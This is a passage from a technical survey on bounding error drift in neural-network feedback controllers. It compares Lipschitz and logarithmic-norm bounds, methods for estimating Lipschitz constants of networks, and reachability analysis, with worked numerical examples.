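The matrix Φ(t, s) describes how that error has changed by time t. If the clean closed loop starts at x̃(s) at time s and runs until time t, Φ(t, s) is the derivative of its final state with respect to its starting state. It solves the linear equation dΦ/dt = JΦ, starting from the identity matrix at time s, where J is the Jacobian of G along that clean run. *Non-asymptotic Error Bounds For Constant Stepsize Stochastic Approximation For Tracking Mobile Agents* (2018) states the formula in this form.

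In the formula, the size of E(s) is at most bε and the norm of Φ(t, s) is at most e^{Λ(t−s)}. Substituting these limits and integrating gives the continuous drift bound, (bε/Λ)(e^{Λt} − 1). The substitution discards information about how each error's effect grows or shrinks and which direction each error points. In the pendulum example, Φ(t, s) is approximately sin x(t)/sin x(s), which is large while the pendulum falls from near the top and small once it approaches the bottom.

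Numerical analysts use the formula for the same purpose as the discrete Grönwall inequality, treating the numerical solution as the perturbed trajectory. *A Priori Estimates for the Global Error Committed by Runge-Kutta Methods* is an example.

The formula has two drawbacks for control. Φ depends on the perturbed states, which are unknown before the run. Using the clean states instead, as in the pendulum table, gives a good approximation for small errors but no guarantee. The formula also requires smooth dynamics and a smooth policy, but networks built from max(0, z) have corners where they are not smooth.

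An exact discrete version needs no derivatives. Let F^j mean j applications of the clean closed-loop map. Then

x̃_H − x_H = Σ [F^{H−k−1}(x̃_{k+1}) − F^{H−k−1}(F(x̃_k))],

where the sum runs over k from 0 to H − 1. Each term starts from two points that differ only by the action error at step k, then lets the clean loop run to the end. Neighbouring terms cancel when added, leaving the difference between the two trajectories.

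Janvier and Meunier (2026), in *Unrolled gradients in disguise*, reach a similar conclusion for learned models of physical systems. They first derive the usual exponential bound, whose rate is the learned model's Lipschitz constant. They then expand the error over two short time steps and find that it depends on the model's Jacobian in particular directions. One term is the Jacobian applied to the model's current error, and another is the mismatch between the true and learned Jacobians in the direction of motion. A large stretch in an unrelated direction would raise the Lipschitz constant but affect neither term.

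### Errors that all push the same way

The triangle inequality adds the lengths of the errors' effects, as if they all pointed in one direction. Independent errors with a mean of zero partly cancel. In the scalar system x_{t+1} = Lx_t + u_t, suppose the actuator adds +ε or −ε at each step with equal probability. The variances then add instead of the lengths, and the root-mean-square drift is

ε·√[(L^{2H} − 1)/(L² − 1)],

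or ε√H when L = 1. The table compares this with the worst case after 100 steps.

| L | Worst case | Root-mean-square drift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10ε | 2.3ε |
| 1 | 100ε | 10ε |
| 1.01 | 170ε | 18ε |
| 1.1 | 137,796ε | 30,072ε |

Random signs reduce the drift most when L is near 1. At L = 1 the reduction keeps growing with the horizon, but for any other L it levels off. At L = 1.1 random signs eventually reduce the drift by a factor of about 4.6, but errors growing by 10% per step increase by the same factor in 16 steps. An unstable loop amplifies the earliest errors most, so the final drift depends mainly on a few errors, too few to cancel much.

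Rounding errors in computer arithmetic provide the best evidence for this kind of cancellation. The worst-case error in a sum of n products is roughly proportional to n. In 2019, Higham and Mary modelled the individual rounding errors as independent with mean zero and obtained a bound that grows like √n and holds with high probability. According to *Beyond atol and rtol* (2026), a paper on testing numerical code for graphics processors, √n matches observed errors far better than n.

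Independence is a strong assumption for a controller, because earlier errors affect the state it reaches and therefore its next action error. Later work on rounding assumes only that each error averages zero given the previous ones. For the scalar system with L = 1, this weaker assumption is enough to apply Azuma's inequality, which gives a high-probability bound on the sum of such errors when each is bounded. The drift at step 100 is then at most about 33ε with at least 99% probability, a third of the worst case.

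Even the weaker condition can fail. *Probabilistic Error Analysis for Inner Products* (2019) relays a warning that local errors are definitely not independent in some known situations. A small bias also matters more as the horizon grows. If the errors average 0.1ε, the bias contributes 10ε after 100 steps at L = 1, about as much as the random part. After 1,000 steps, the bias contributes 100ε and the random part 32ε. *Bias- and Variance-Aware Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis for Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2024) therefore includes bias in its error model instead of assuming it is zero.

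A per-step certificate gives no information about the average error, so the smaller bound needs a separate justification. No such justification exists when a camera has slipped or an attacker chooses the errors.

### Ignoring the sign in continuous time

Grönwall's bound can grow exponentially even when the loop converges, as the system dx/dt = −x + u showed. The bound is looser when the loop converges faster. For dx/dt = −10x, two trajectories that start 1 apart are 0.000045 apart after one unit of time, but the inequality allows a gap of e^{10}, or about 22,000.

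The bound is loose because a Lipschitz constant is the same for G and −G, and −G describes the system running backwards in time. Gaps in this system do grow like e^{10t} when it runs backwards. According to *The logarithmic norm. History and modern theory* (Söderlind, 2006), Germund Dahlquist introduced the logarithmic norm in his 1958 thesis to get error bounds that distinguish between forward and backward time.

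For a matrix A, the logarithmic norm is

μ(A) = lim (‖I + hA‖ − 1)/h as h shrinks to zero from above.

The matrix I + hA is one short Euler step of dx/dt = Ax. Its norm is the largest factor by which the step can multiply a gap, so μ(A) is the largest rate at which a gap can start to grow. Replacing ‖I + hA‖ with its upper estimate 1 + h‖A‖ would give ‖A‖, which is never negative and so can't show that gaps shrink. For A = −10, the step multiplies gaps by 1 − 10h, so μ(A) = −10, while ‖A‖ = 10.

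*What Is the Logarithmic Norm?* (2022) proves that the gap between two trajectories of a linear system x′ = Ax grows by at most a factor of e^{μ(A)t}, where μ(A) is the logarithmic norm of A, and that no smaller rate works for every t ≥ 0. It also gives formulas for μ(A) in the common norms. In the Euclidean norm, μ(A) is the largest eigenvalue of (A + Aᵀ)/2. In the maximum norm, it is the largest row total when each row's diagonal entry keeps its sign and the other entries are replaced by their absolute values.

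For a nonlinear closed loop, μ is the largest logarithmic norm of its Jacobian at any state, also called the one-sided Lipschitz constant. With one state variable, it is the largest slope of G, whereas Λ is the largest size of the slope. The earlier derivation then goes through with μ in place of Λ:

dδ/dt ≤ μδ + bε.

If μ = −c is negative, the drift from a common start is at most (bε/c)(1 − e^{−ct}), which never exceeds bε/c. Davydov and Bullo list this bounded response to input errors among the main advantages of contracting systems. For dx/dt = −10x + u, the drift stays below 0.1ε and approaches that value under a constant error of size ε. The bound with Λ = 10 is about 2,200ε after one unit of time.

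The two-variable loop by Jafarpour and colleagues shows several of these losses in one system. All the rates below use straight-line distance.

| How the growth rate is computed | Rate |
|---|---|
| Composed Lipschitz constant | 7.24 |
| Lipschitz constant of the closed loop | 5.39 |
| Logarithmic norms of the dynamics and the feedback, added | −0.38 |
| Logarithmic norm of the closed loop | −1.92 |
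| Long-run rate, from the eigenvalues | −3 |

The first two rates allow exponential growth even though the loop converges. Adding the logarithmic norms of the parts also combines separate bounds, but it preserves enough of the signs to prove stability. It bounds the drift by 2.6ε, while the logarithmic norm of the whole loop bounds it by 0.52ε.

The logarithmic norm still depends on the choice of norm. If distance is the sum of the coordinate differences, μ for this loop is 0, so the drift bound grows linearly. Taking the largest value over all states also loses information, just as a global L does. The pendulum has μ = 1 because of the states near the top, so its bound does not improve.

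Recent papers on learned systems still use Lipschitz constants as rates, despite the repair. Cheng and colleagues add three nonnegative terms to get the rate β, so their bound cannot level off, no matter how stable the expert is. Janvier and Meunier's exponential bound has the same limitation.

### When the bound exceeds the state space

If the state has to stay in a region of diameter D, the drift can never exceed D, so a drift bound is useful only while it is smaller than D. For L above 1, replacing the safety margin with D in the formula for the guaranteed horizon gives the last step before the bound passes D. In the running example with ε = 0.01, suppose the state can range only from −1 to 1, so D = 2. With the composed constant of 1.9, the bound is 1.88 at step 8 and 3.57 at step 9, so it is useful only through step 8.

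The Van der Pol oscillator's position and velocity must each stay between −5 and 5, so the allowed region has a diameter of about 14. With an action error of 0.01, the bound from the composed constant exceeds this diameter by step 10 (one second) at the latest. Making the error 10,000 times smaller delays this only to about step 19. The policy kept the oscillator within its limits in all 500 test runs of 50 steps.

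A certificate can also fail for reasons other than a loose bound. Daneshvar Garmroodi and Drgoňa had a simple policy imitate a neural one that steers around an obstacle. They measured clearance as the squared distance from the obstacle's centre minus the obstacle's squared radius. At some states the imitator reached, its action was off by 0.35. The first step of the drift bound, before any error compounds, then requires a clearance of at least 1.05, but the neural policy's path left only 0.06. The failed certificate was consistent with the outcome, since the imitator entered the obstacle in 60.8% of runs.

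The oscillator's bound at step 50 still holds, but the limits on position and velocity already rule out every state that it rules out.

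## Lipschitz constants of neural controllers

Evaluating the composed constant L_x + b·L_π requires L_π, but computing L_π exactly for a deep network is NP-hard (Syed and Hu, 2025, *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*). Practical methods therefore prove an upper bound, while searching for the steepest slope gives a lower bound. *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2024) defines the tightness of an upper bound as the steepest slope found divided by the bound, so a tightness of 1 means the bound is exact.

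### Multiplying the layers

A feedforward network alternates between linear layers, which multiply by a weight matrix and add a bias, and activation functions such as the ReLU, max(0, z). A ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so only the matrices can stretch distances. Multiplying the norms of all the matrices therefore gives an upper bound on L_π. This bound takes very little computation, and Syed and Hu call it arguably the most popular one for large networks.

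For example, suppose the actuator in the running example can push only in the negative direction, and by at most 0.7. A network with two hidden neurons can represent a suitable policy:

u = −0.7·max(0, x) + 0.7·max(0, x − 1).

The action is 0 for negative x, falls linearly to −0.7 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at −0.7, so its Lipschitz constant is 0.7. The first layer maps x to (x, x − 1), which stretches distances by √2, and the output weights (−0.7, 0.7) have norm 0.7√2. Multiplying these two factors gives 1.4, twice the true constant.

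The product is too large because the two layers stretch different directions. Changing x moves both hidden neurons the same way, while the output responds most strongly when they move in opposite ways. Multiplying the norms ignores this mismatch, which can occur at every layer of a deep network. If each of ten layers inflated the product by a factor of 2, it would be about 1,000 times too large.

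In *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) give an extreme case, a randomly generated network with 30 layers of 128 neurons. The product of its norms is 3.07 × 10^10, but its slope at the centre of the test region is 0.0015. The network may be steeper elsewhere, so some of this gap may not be error in the bound.

### Semidefinite programmes

LipSDP (Fazlyab et al., 2019) gets a tighter bound by using one more fact about activation functions. If an activation function's slope stays between 0 and 1, as it does for ReLU and tanh, then changing a neuron's input by δz changes its output by some δh between 0 and δz. Therefore δh(δz − δh) is never negative.

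LipSDP gives each neuron i a nonnegative weight λ_i and looks for the smallest γ such that

|δu|² + Σ 2λ_i δh_i(δz_i − δh_i) ≤ γ|δx|²

for all possible changes. Since the sum is never negative, |δu|² is at most γ|δx|², and √γ is a valid Lipschitz constant. Finding the best weights is a semidefinite programme, a type of convex optimisation over matrices. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, presents the same formulation for activation functions with other slope limits.

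In the two-neuron example, setting both weights and γ to 0.49 satisfies the inequality, because the right-hand side minus the left-hand side is then 0.49(δx − δh₁ − δh₂)², which is never negative. LipSDP therefore gives √0.49 = 0.7, the exact constant. Syed and Hu show that the product of the norms corresponds to one choice of weights in the same programme, so LipSDP's optimal bound is never looser than the product.

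LipSDP can still be too large because it ignores the biases. The network

u = −0.7·max(0, x) + 0.7·max(0, −x)

is just another way to write u = −0.7x, but both methods give 1.4. With a bias of 1 on each hidden neuron, both neurons would be active near zero and the slope there would really be −1.4. No method that looks only at the weights can tell these two networks apart.

The programme also requires much more computation as networks grow. In tests by Xu and Sivaranjani on networks with 30 to 70 layers, the standard version did not finish within an hour. ECLipsE, one of its successors, solves a small semidefinite programme for each layer in turn. ECLipsE-Fast replaces each of these programmes with a formula, which takes almost no time but gives a looser bound. Syed and Hu derive similar formulas. On three-layer digit classifiers with 100 to 400 neurons per layer, their best formula gave bounds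 3–8% lower than ECLipsE-Fast's.

### Constants over a region

A controller only has to work over a limited range of states, and within that range many neurons may never switch on or off. Xu and Sivaranjani use this to compute a local Lipschitz constant. They evaluate the network at the centre of a region, then bound how far each neuron's input can move from its central value. If a ReLU's input stays positive throughout the region, its slope is 1, and if the input stays negative, its slope is 0. Only the remaining neurons need the full range of slopes from 0 to 1. The method goes through the network layer by layer, using the results for earlier layers to narrow the ranges in later ones.

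For the network that represents −0.7x, restricting x to values between 0.1 and 1 fixes both neurons, and the bound becomes exactly 0.7. For x between −1 and 1, both neurons can switch, so the bound returns to 1.4. Branch and bound removes the excess by splitting the region at zero into two pieces, each with a constant of 0.7. The larger constant holds for the whole region because the straight path between any two states divides into segments that each lie in one piece.

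With enough splitting, this approach can find the exact constant of a ReLU network. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) lists exact methods based on branch and bound and on mixed-integer programming, and reports that they take exponential time.

Local bounds can be very tight over small regions. For the 30-layer random network, Xu and Sivaranjani's bounds came close to the central slope of 0.0015 once the region was small enough. The bound from their most accurate variant dropped sharply at a radius of 1/25. But a local constant applies to the drift bound only while both trajectories stay inside the region, and proving that they do requires the same kind of induction as an action certificate over a region.

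### Layers with a built-in limit

A designer can bound the Lipschitz constant in advance, rather than estimate it after training, by building the network from layers that never increase the distance between two inputs. Scaling the network's input and output by √γ each then gives the policy a Lipschitz constant of at most γ, whatever weights training produces. The main designs differ in how closely the network can approach this bound.

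- Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its norm. The direction that the matrix stretches most then keeps its length, but all the others may shrink. After several layers, the network can be much flatter than its limit allows.
- Orthogonal layers preserve length in every direction, or in as many directions as the layer's shape permits, so less of the allowance is lost.
- Sandwich layers place one matrix before the activation function and another after it, and constrain the two together. Either matrix may stretch distances as long as the layer as a whole does not.

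Barbara and colleagues compared such designs on the video game Pong, where the policy sees images of the screen. With a Lipschitz limit of 20 or less, neither spectral normalisation nor AOL, which scales weight matrices to make them almost orthogonal, produced a winning policy. Sandwich layers won with a limit of 10 and withstood much more noise than an unconstrained network. A seemingly reasonable limit can therefore be too strict if the design keeps the network's actual Lipschitz constant far below it.

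### Measurements on controllers

Most published figures on tightness and running time come from image classifiers or random networks, and few come from control policies. The two cases below involve actual control loops, but neither directly compares a proved bound with the steepest slope of the same network.

In *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026) trained a network to imitate a model predictive controller for a chemical reactor. The network takes four concentrations as input and sets the concentration of one feed. It has three hidden layers of 32 neurons. During training, they adjusted the weights to keep the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants below 3.5, and the final product was 3.4999. The steepest slope they found in the original controller was 3.15, based on 10,000 sampled states.

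If the network reproduces that slope, the product overstates its constant by at most 11%. The overstatement could be larger if the network smooths out a short steep stretch, which it can do while still matching the controller's actions closely. Even so, the result suggests the product can be reasonably tight when training limits it from the start.

Alsmeier and colleagues use the Lipschitz constants of both the original controller and the network to bound the policy error over the whole region. Between a training sample and a state a distance δ away, the controller's action can change by at most 3.15δ and the network's by at most 3.5δ. With an error of up to 0.01 at the sample itself, keeping the total within 0.05 requires δ = 0.006. Covering the region this densely took 6.4 million samples. If the bound on the network's constant, L_π, had been twice as large, they would have needed about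 35 million, because the number of samples in four dimensions grows with the fourth power of 1/δ.

In 100 test runs, the largest error was 0.00086, far below the certified 0.05. But the certificate depends on the slope of 3.15, which was found by a search and is only a lower bound on the original controller's Lipschitz constant. If the controller is steeper somewhere between the sampled states, the error there could exceed 0.05.

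The other case is a simulated spacecraft that has to dock with another. A linear controller steers it, and a neural network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons adds a correction. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) bounds the disturbance gain, which is the largest ratio of the error in position and velocity to the error in thrust, with both errors measured over the whole run. The bound depends on how the analysis treats the network.

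| Treatment of the network | Bound on disturbance gain |
|---|---|
| One Lipschitz constant, from closed formulas | 2.01–2.10 |
| One Lipschitz constant, from ECLipsE | 1.96 |
| One Lipschitz constant, from a solver for LipSDP | 1.79 |
| All neurons analysed together with the dynamics | 1.15 |

In this loop, estimating the constant with LipSDP instead of a fast formula removes about a third of the excess over 1.15. The joint analysis uses the same inequalities for the neurons as LipSDP, so the remaining two thirds or so comes from reducing the network to a single number.

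Wang and colleagues also tested the methods on artificial loops with 50 neurons per layer, using a laptop with 16 GB of memory. The joint analysis ran out of memory at 80 layers, and their solver for LipSDP handled 100 layers but not 5,000. The closed formulas still worked at 5,000 layers, where ECLipsE took more than an hour. These limits matter much less for the reactor and docking controllers, which have only two or three hidden layers, than for large image models.

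### How the horizon magnifies an estimation error

An error in L_π carries over to the composed constant L and compounds over the horizon H. Overstating L by 10% multiplies L^H by 1.1^H, which is roughly 14,000 for H = 100. The drift bound grows by somewhat less because its denominator, L − 1, also increases. The next table shows how much the bound grows when the true L is 1.1.

| Overstatement of L | H = 10 | H = 50 | H = 100 |
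|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.05 times | 1.5 times | 2.4 times |
| 5% | 1.3 times | 7.5 times | 85 times |
| 10% | 1.7 times | 56 times | 6,563 times |

The guaranteed horizon is less sensitive to an overstated L, because it depends on the logarithm of the bound. With a safety margin of 1 and bε = 0.01, overstating L by 10% shortens the horizon from 25 steps to 16.

In the running example, replacing the true L_π of 0.7 with the product bound of 1.4 raises the composed constant from 1.9 to 2.6. For an action deviation of 0.01, the drift bound after 20 steps then rises from about 4,200 to 1.2 million. Both bounds are useless, but doubling the estimate of L_π made the second about 300 times larger than the first.

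A small overstatement can also matter in a real design. In a second example, Alsmeier and colleagues control a drone's altitude and use the geometric formula to decide how far its planned path must stay from the altitude and velocity limits. Their comparison applies the same actions to both systems, so the growth factor is L_x alone. With L_x = 1.05, the required distance after 29 steps is 9.41, while the permitted ranges are 60 m in altitude and 50 m/s in velocity.

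Although 1.05 is a valid bound, the smallest constant for these dynamics in straight-line distance is about 1.025. That value gives a safety margin of 6.35, so overstating the constant by 2.4% made the margin 48% larger than necessary. Raising 1.05 by another 10% would give a margin of 62.6. The margin applies at both ends of each range, so no permitted states would be left and the controller could not plan 30 steps ahead.

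### A smoother policy can have a less stable loop

Training the policy for a small L_π improves the bounds and reduces the action deviation that a given observation error can cause, but it may also remove the feedback that keeps the loop stable.

In the running example with an observation error of up to 0.1, a policy with gain 0.7 has an action deviation of up to 0.07 and L = 0.5, so its drift never exceeds 0.14. A policy with gain 0.1 has an action deviation of only up to 0.01, but its closed loop is 1.2x − 0.1x = 1.1x, so its drift can reach 11.6 after 50 steps.

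The composed constant ranks these policies in the wrong order because it treats all feedback as making errors grow. The constant is 1.9 for the policy with gain 0.7 and 1.3 for the one with gain 0.1, and their drift bounds after 50 steps are 6.7 × 10^12 and about 17,000, respectively. A designer who minimised this bound would therefore choose the policy with gain 0.1, whose loop is unstable.

The following table shows a wider range of gains, with the same observation error of 0.1.

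| Gain | Action deviation | Composed constant | True L | Largest drift after 50 steps | Clean state after 50 steps, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 9,100 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 11.6 | 117 |
| 0.3 | 0.03 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.005 |
| 0.7 | 0.07 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.14 | about 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.12 | 2.4 | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 2.1 | 0.21 | 3.3 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 0.005 |

A gain of 1.2 gives the smallest drift of any policy that stabilises the system. Above 1.2, the policy overcorrects, and reducing the gain lowers both the action deviation and L. Below 1.2, reducing the gain still lowers the action deviation, but L rises, and at a gain of 0.2 the loop stops contracting.

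The policy with zero gain has no drift because it ignores its observations, but its clean trajectory runs away and the perturbed trajectory follows it exactly.

There is also a general limit. If the action is simply added to the dynamics, as it is here, the triangle inequality bounds L from both sides:

L_x − b·L_π ≤ L ≤ L_x + b·L_π.

A small L_π brings the two limits on L closer together but doesn't make L small. For a gain of 0.7, L could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.9. For a gain of 0.1, it must lie between 1.1 and 1.3, which rules out a contraction. When L_x is above 1, the loop can contract in the chosen norm only if L_π is greater than (L_x − 1)/b.

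### When smoother policies do better

In published experiments, limiting a policy's Lipschitz constant has nevertheless often improved its performance under noise. Wu and colleagues trained policies to imitate an expert and added a penalty whenever the product of the layers' norms exceeded a chosen cap. They disturbed the observations with random noise and two kinds of attack. The table compares average rewards without and with the cap, under the most harmful disturbance for each task.

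| Task | Cap | Reward without noise | Reward under the worst disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 50 | 3,340 → 3,330 | 889 → 1,094 |
| Walker2d | 30 | 4,378 → 4,370 | 1,394 → 2,268 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5,399 → 5,313 | 2,348 → 3,548 |
| CartPole | 10 | 483 → 473 | 186 → 207 |

Results varied widely between episodes, with standard deviations above 1,000 for Walker2d and Humanoid, and each method had only four training runs. But the effect had the same direction in all four tasks, and the cap reduced reward by less than 3% when there was no noise. This suggests that the policies kept the necessary feedback and lost mainly unnecessary slope. When Wu and colleagues set the cap too low, the policies could still resist noise but often performed worse without it.

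Their theoretical guarantee would not reveal this problem. It compares a policy's reward with and without noise, and bounds the loss by a constant times L_π and the size of the observation error. A policy that ignores its observations loses nothing by this measure. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a strict cap can prevent the policy from copying the expert and that the resulting loss must be added to the bound.

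Barbara and colleagues found a similar optimum when they trained policies to swing up a pendulum and balance it. Without disturbances, the best policy has sharp boundaries where the motor torque changes sign, so a tiny observation error near a boundary can reverse the action. Limiting the Lipschitz constant to 4 smoothed these boundaries and lowered the reward only from −153 to −157. The smoother policy kept the pendulum upright with a delay of 0.1 seconds or under a small attack on its observations, but the unconstrained policy did not. With a limit of 3, however, the closed loop performed worse.

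The running example shows why smoothing can help with a delay. If the policy acts on the previous state, the loop becomes x_{t+1} = 1.2x_t − k·x_{t−1}, where k is the gain. Without a delay, the loop is stable for gains between 0.2 and 2.2. The delay lowers the upper limit to 1. The gain of 1.2, which was best without a delay, now makes oscillations grow by about 10% per step, while a gain of 0.7 remains stable. The lower limit stays at 0.2, so a gain of 0.1 is unstable in both cases.

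Smoothing should therefore help when the policy reacts more strongly than stabilisation requires, as networks often do after ordinary training. It should hurt when the system is unstable without control and the Lipschitz cap leaves too little feedback to stabilise it.

In both sets of noise experiments, the policies had a training objective besides smoothness. Wu and colleagues' policies had to match an expert, and Barbara and colleagues' had to earn reward in the closed loop. If training only minimised L_π, nothing would limit the smoothing. A drop in noise-free performance is a useful warning that the cap is too strict, but a policy can lose some stability before its reward changes noticeably.

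One way to avoid the conflict is to limit the Lipschitz constant of only the part of the policy that does not stabilise the system. The docking controller has this structure because its network adds a correction to a linear controller. The network's Lipschitz constant then serves as L_e, so making the correction smoother lowers the growth factor L + b·L_e. In the running example, making the whole policy smoother would eventually push L above 1.

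Another option is to require stability directly during training. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) trains a neural controller together with a neural Lyapunov function, a function of the state that must keep decreasing until the system is close to its target. Both networks have built-in Lipschitz limits, which also bound their higher derivatives and speed up the branch-and-bound check that the function decreases. The limits make the networks less flexible, and Wei and colleagues suggest allowing the controller a larger Lipschitz constant if needed.

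## Reachable sets compared with the scalar bound

Reachability analysis replaces the single growth factor L with a sequence of sets, one for each step. Each set contains every state the loop can reach at that step from any allowed starting state under any allowed errors. If no set contains an unsafe state, the loop is safe over the whole horizon. A set can be long in one direction and short in another, and the computation can account for feedback that cancels growth in the dynamics.

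The regions also bound the drift. Suppose the only starting state is x_0 and every action may be off by up to ε. Then the clean trajectory and all perturbed trajectories lie inside the computed regions, so the drift at step t is at most the distance from x_t to the farthest point of that step's region.

### One step of the computation

Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, use a widely adopted algorithm called CROWN. One step of the loop has three parts:

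1. Bound the network's output over the current set by two linear functions of the state, one below and one above. CROWN replaces each activation function with a pair of straight lines and combines the lines through the layers.
2. Substitute these linear functions for the action in the dynamics. Nonlinear terms in the dynamics, such as sines, get linear bounds in the same way.
3. Enclose all the possible next states in a simple set, usually a box with one interval per state variable. The next step starts from this box.

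The substitution preserves the feedback. In the running example, suppose the state starts between 0.9 and 1.1. The policy u = −0.7x then outputs an action between −0.77 and −0.63. As in the box example by Jafarpour and colleagues, an analysis that keeps only these ranges allows impossible pairs, such as the state 0.9 with the action −0.77. Substituting u = −0.7x first gives a next state of 0.5x, which rules out such pairs.

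| Step | State and action as separate intervals | Width | Linear relation kept | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.31 to 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.1 |
| 2 | −0.11 to 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.225 to 0.275 | 0.05 |
| 3 | −0.56 to 0.81 | 1.37 | 0.113 to 0.138 | 0.025 |

With separate intervals, the width grows at each step by a factor of 1.9, the composed constant 1.2 + 0.7, and reaches about 75,000 after 20 steps. With the linear relation, the width halves at each step, as it does in the real loop. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) reports the same large accumulation of error when the network and the dynamics are analysed separately.

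Action errors of up to 0.07 extend the interval by 0.07 at each end. The half-width r then follows the rule r → 0.5r + 0.07, which is the one-step rule for drift with the true L. In this one-dimensional loop, the reachable set therefore gives the same drift bound of 0.14 without requiring L in advance.

### Why the sets can still swell

The linear bounds on a network are usually not exact. Over inputs from −r to r, the function max(0, z) lies below the line (z + r)/2 and above the line αz for any α between 0 and 1. The gap between these lines widens as r grows.

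The earlier two-neuron version of −0.7x, which is −0.7·max(0, x) + 0.7·max(0, −x), shows this effect. If the state lies between −r and r, the linear bounds limit the next state to a half-width of (1.2 − 0.7α)r. This is exact at α = 1, where it equals 0.5r, but rises to 0.85r at α = 0.5. With α = 0, the computed set grows by a fifth at every step, although the real one halves. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) explains how verifiers can search for good slopes with gradient methods. Even so, some gap between the computed and real sets normally remains in a deep network.

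As with local Lipschitz constants, splitting the set at zero removes the excess, whatever the value of α.

Enclosing the reachable set in an upright box at every step causes a separate loss of precision. Consider a loop with two state variables that turns the state by 45° around the origin at each step and shrinks it by a fifth, so its Lipschitz constant in straight-line distance is 0.8. An upright box must be √2 times as wide as a square to contain it after a 45° turn, so the box's width grows by a factor of 1.13 per step. After eight steps, the computed box is 2.7 times as wide as the starting one, while the real set and the scalar bound have both shrunk to 0.17 times their original size, so the scalar bound is tighter here.

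Both losses compound. A larger set leaves more neurons undecided, meaning their inputs can be positive or negative within the set. The linear bounds on those neurons are looser, so the next set is larger again.

How fast the computed reachable sets widen depends on the network's weights as well as on the function it computes. Chaudhury and colleagues trained two policies for a unicycle, a simple vehicle with a position and a heading, and penalised the volume of the computed sets more heavily for one of them. The two policies behaved nearly identically in sampled trajectories, but the one with the heavier penalty had much tighter computed sets. A wide computed set is therefore weak evidence that a loop is unstable.

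### Several steps at once

Concrete reachability analyses the steps one by one and computes a new enclosure after each. Symbolic reachability treats several steps as one function and encloses only the final result. In the turning example, two steps make a 90° turn, which maps an upright square exactly onto another upright square. Enclosing only every second result therefore gives the true width of 0.17 after eight steps.

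*Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) notes that verifying T steps in one go requires T copies of the network and can become intractable. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues, 2025) describes a common benchmark in which a controller with 500 neurons steers a simplified car with four state variables over 50 steps. Treating the whole run symbolically would involve 25,000 neurons. In an exact encoding, every undecided neuron needs a yes/no variable, which can double the number of cases.

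According to *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026), the complexity of exact sets grows in proportion to the number of undecided neurons, which depends on the sizes of the starting set and the network and on the number of steps. Replacing the exact treatment of some neurons with looser convex enclosures limits this complexity but makes the sets larger.

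There are several compromises between the two extremes:

- An analysis can work symbolically through blocks of about ten steps and form a box only between blocks.
- It can carry a linear formula for the current state in terms of the starting state, plus a small interval for everything the formula misses. In the turning example the formula simply turns with the state, so nothing swells. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, use this representation.
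- It can apply fast linear bounds to the unrolled loop and split only where they are too loose. The method in *Closing the Loop* does this for both the neurons and the nonlinear dynamics, and graphics processors handle many pieces in parallel.

Splitting the starting set can be faster than using a more elaborate bound. On a two-variable system with a tiny network of two five-neuron layers, *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* used splitting to obtain sets five times tighter than those from an earlier semidefinite method without splitting, in 1/150 of the time.

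Shen and Chou also compared their step-by-step method with bounds computed jointly across ten steps, using a random network with three layers of 96 neurons. The joint bounds were only slightly tighter, and the step-by-step method was about 100 times faster. Some of that speedup came from the implementation rather than the method itself. Ten steps is also a short horizon, over which little error can build up.

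### Measured times and sizes

Precise methods can still take hours on small systems. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) reports how long it takes to verify that a loop reaches its goal and avoids unsafe states. The forward analysis starts from the initial states. A combined method analyzes the last few steps backwards instead, by computing the states from which the loop is sure to reach the goal and those from which it might become unsafe. The table gives the times for the medium-sized controllers.

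| System | Steps | Forward only, both properties | Combined, reaching the goal | Combined, avoiding unsafe states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actuated cart | 20 | 2.2 s | 10 s | 6.6 s |
| Simplified car | 50 | 1,158 s | 261 s | 260 s |
| Aircraft attitude | 10 | 5,823 s | 7,349 s | 3,459 s |

The combined method needs a separate run for each property, so it roughly halves the total time for the car but increases it for the other two systems. The aircraft, which has six state variables compared with the car's four, takes the longest despite having the shortest horizon. This suggests that the horizon is not the main obstacle in these problems.

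Faster methods produce looser sets. Shen and Chou computed reachable sets over 100 steps for six simulated quadrotors linked by spring-like forces, with 72 state variables in total, in 0.2 seconds on one graphics card. The sets were on average 1.37 times as wide in position as the range covered by 100,000 sampled trajectories. Samples rarely reach the extreme corners of a 72-dimensional set, so the true excess width is probably below 37%.

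A robot arm with ten joints was harder. After 100 steps, the reachable set for the tip of the arm was 1.8 times as wide as the samples in one direction and twice as wide in the other. Splitting the starting set into 512 pieces reduced both ratios to about 1.5 and raised the computation time from 0.05 to 0.39 seconds.

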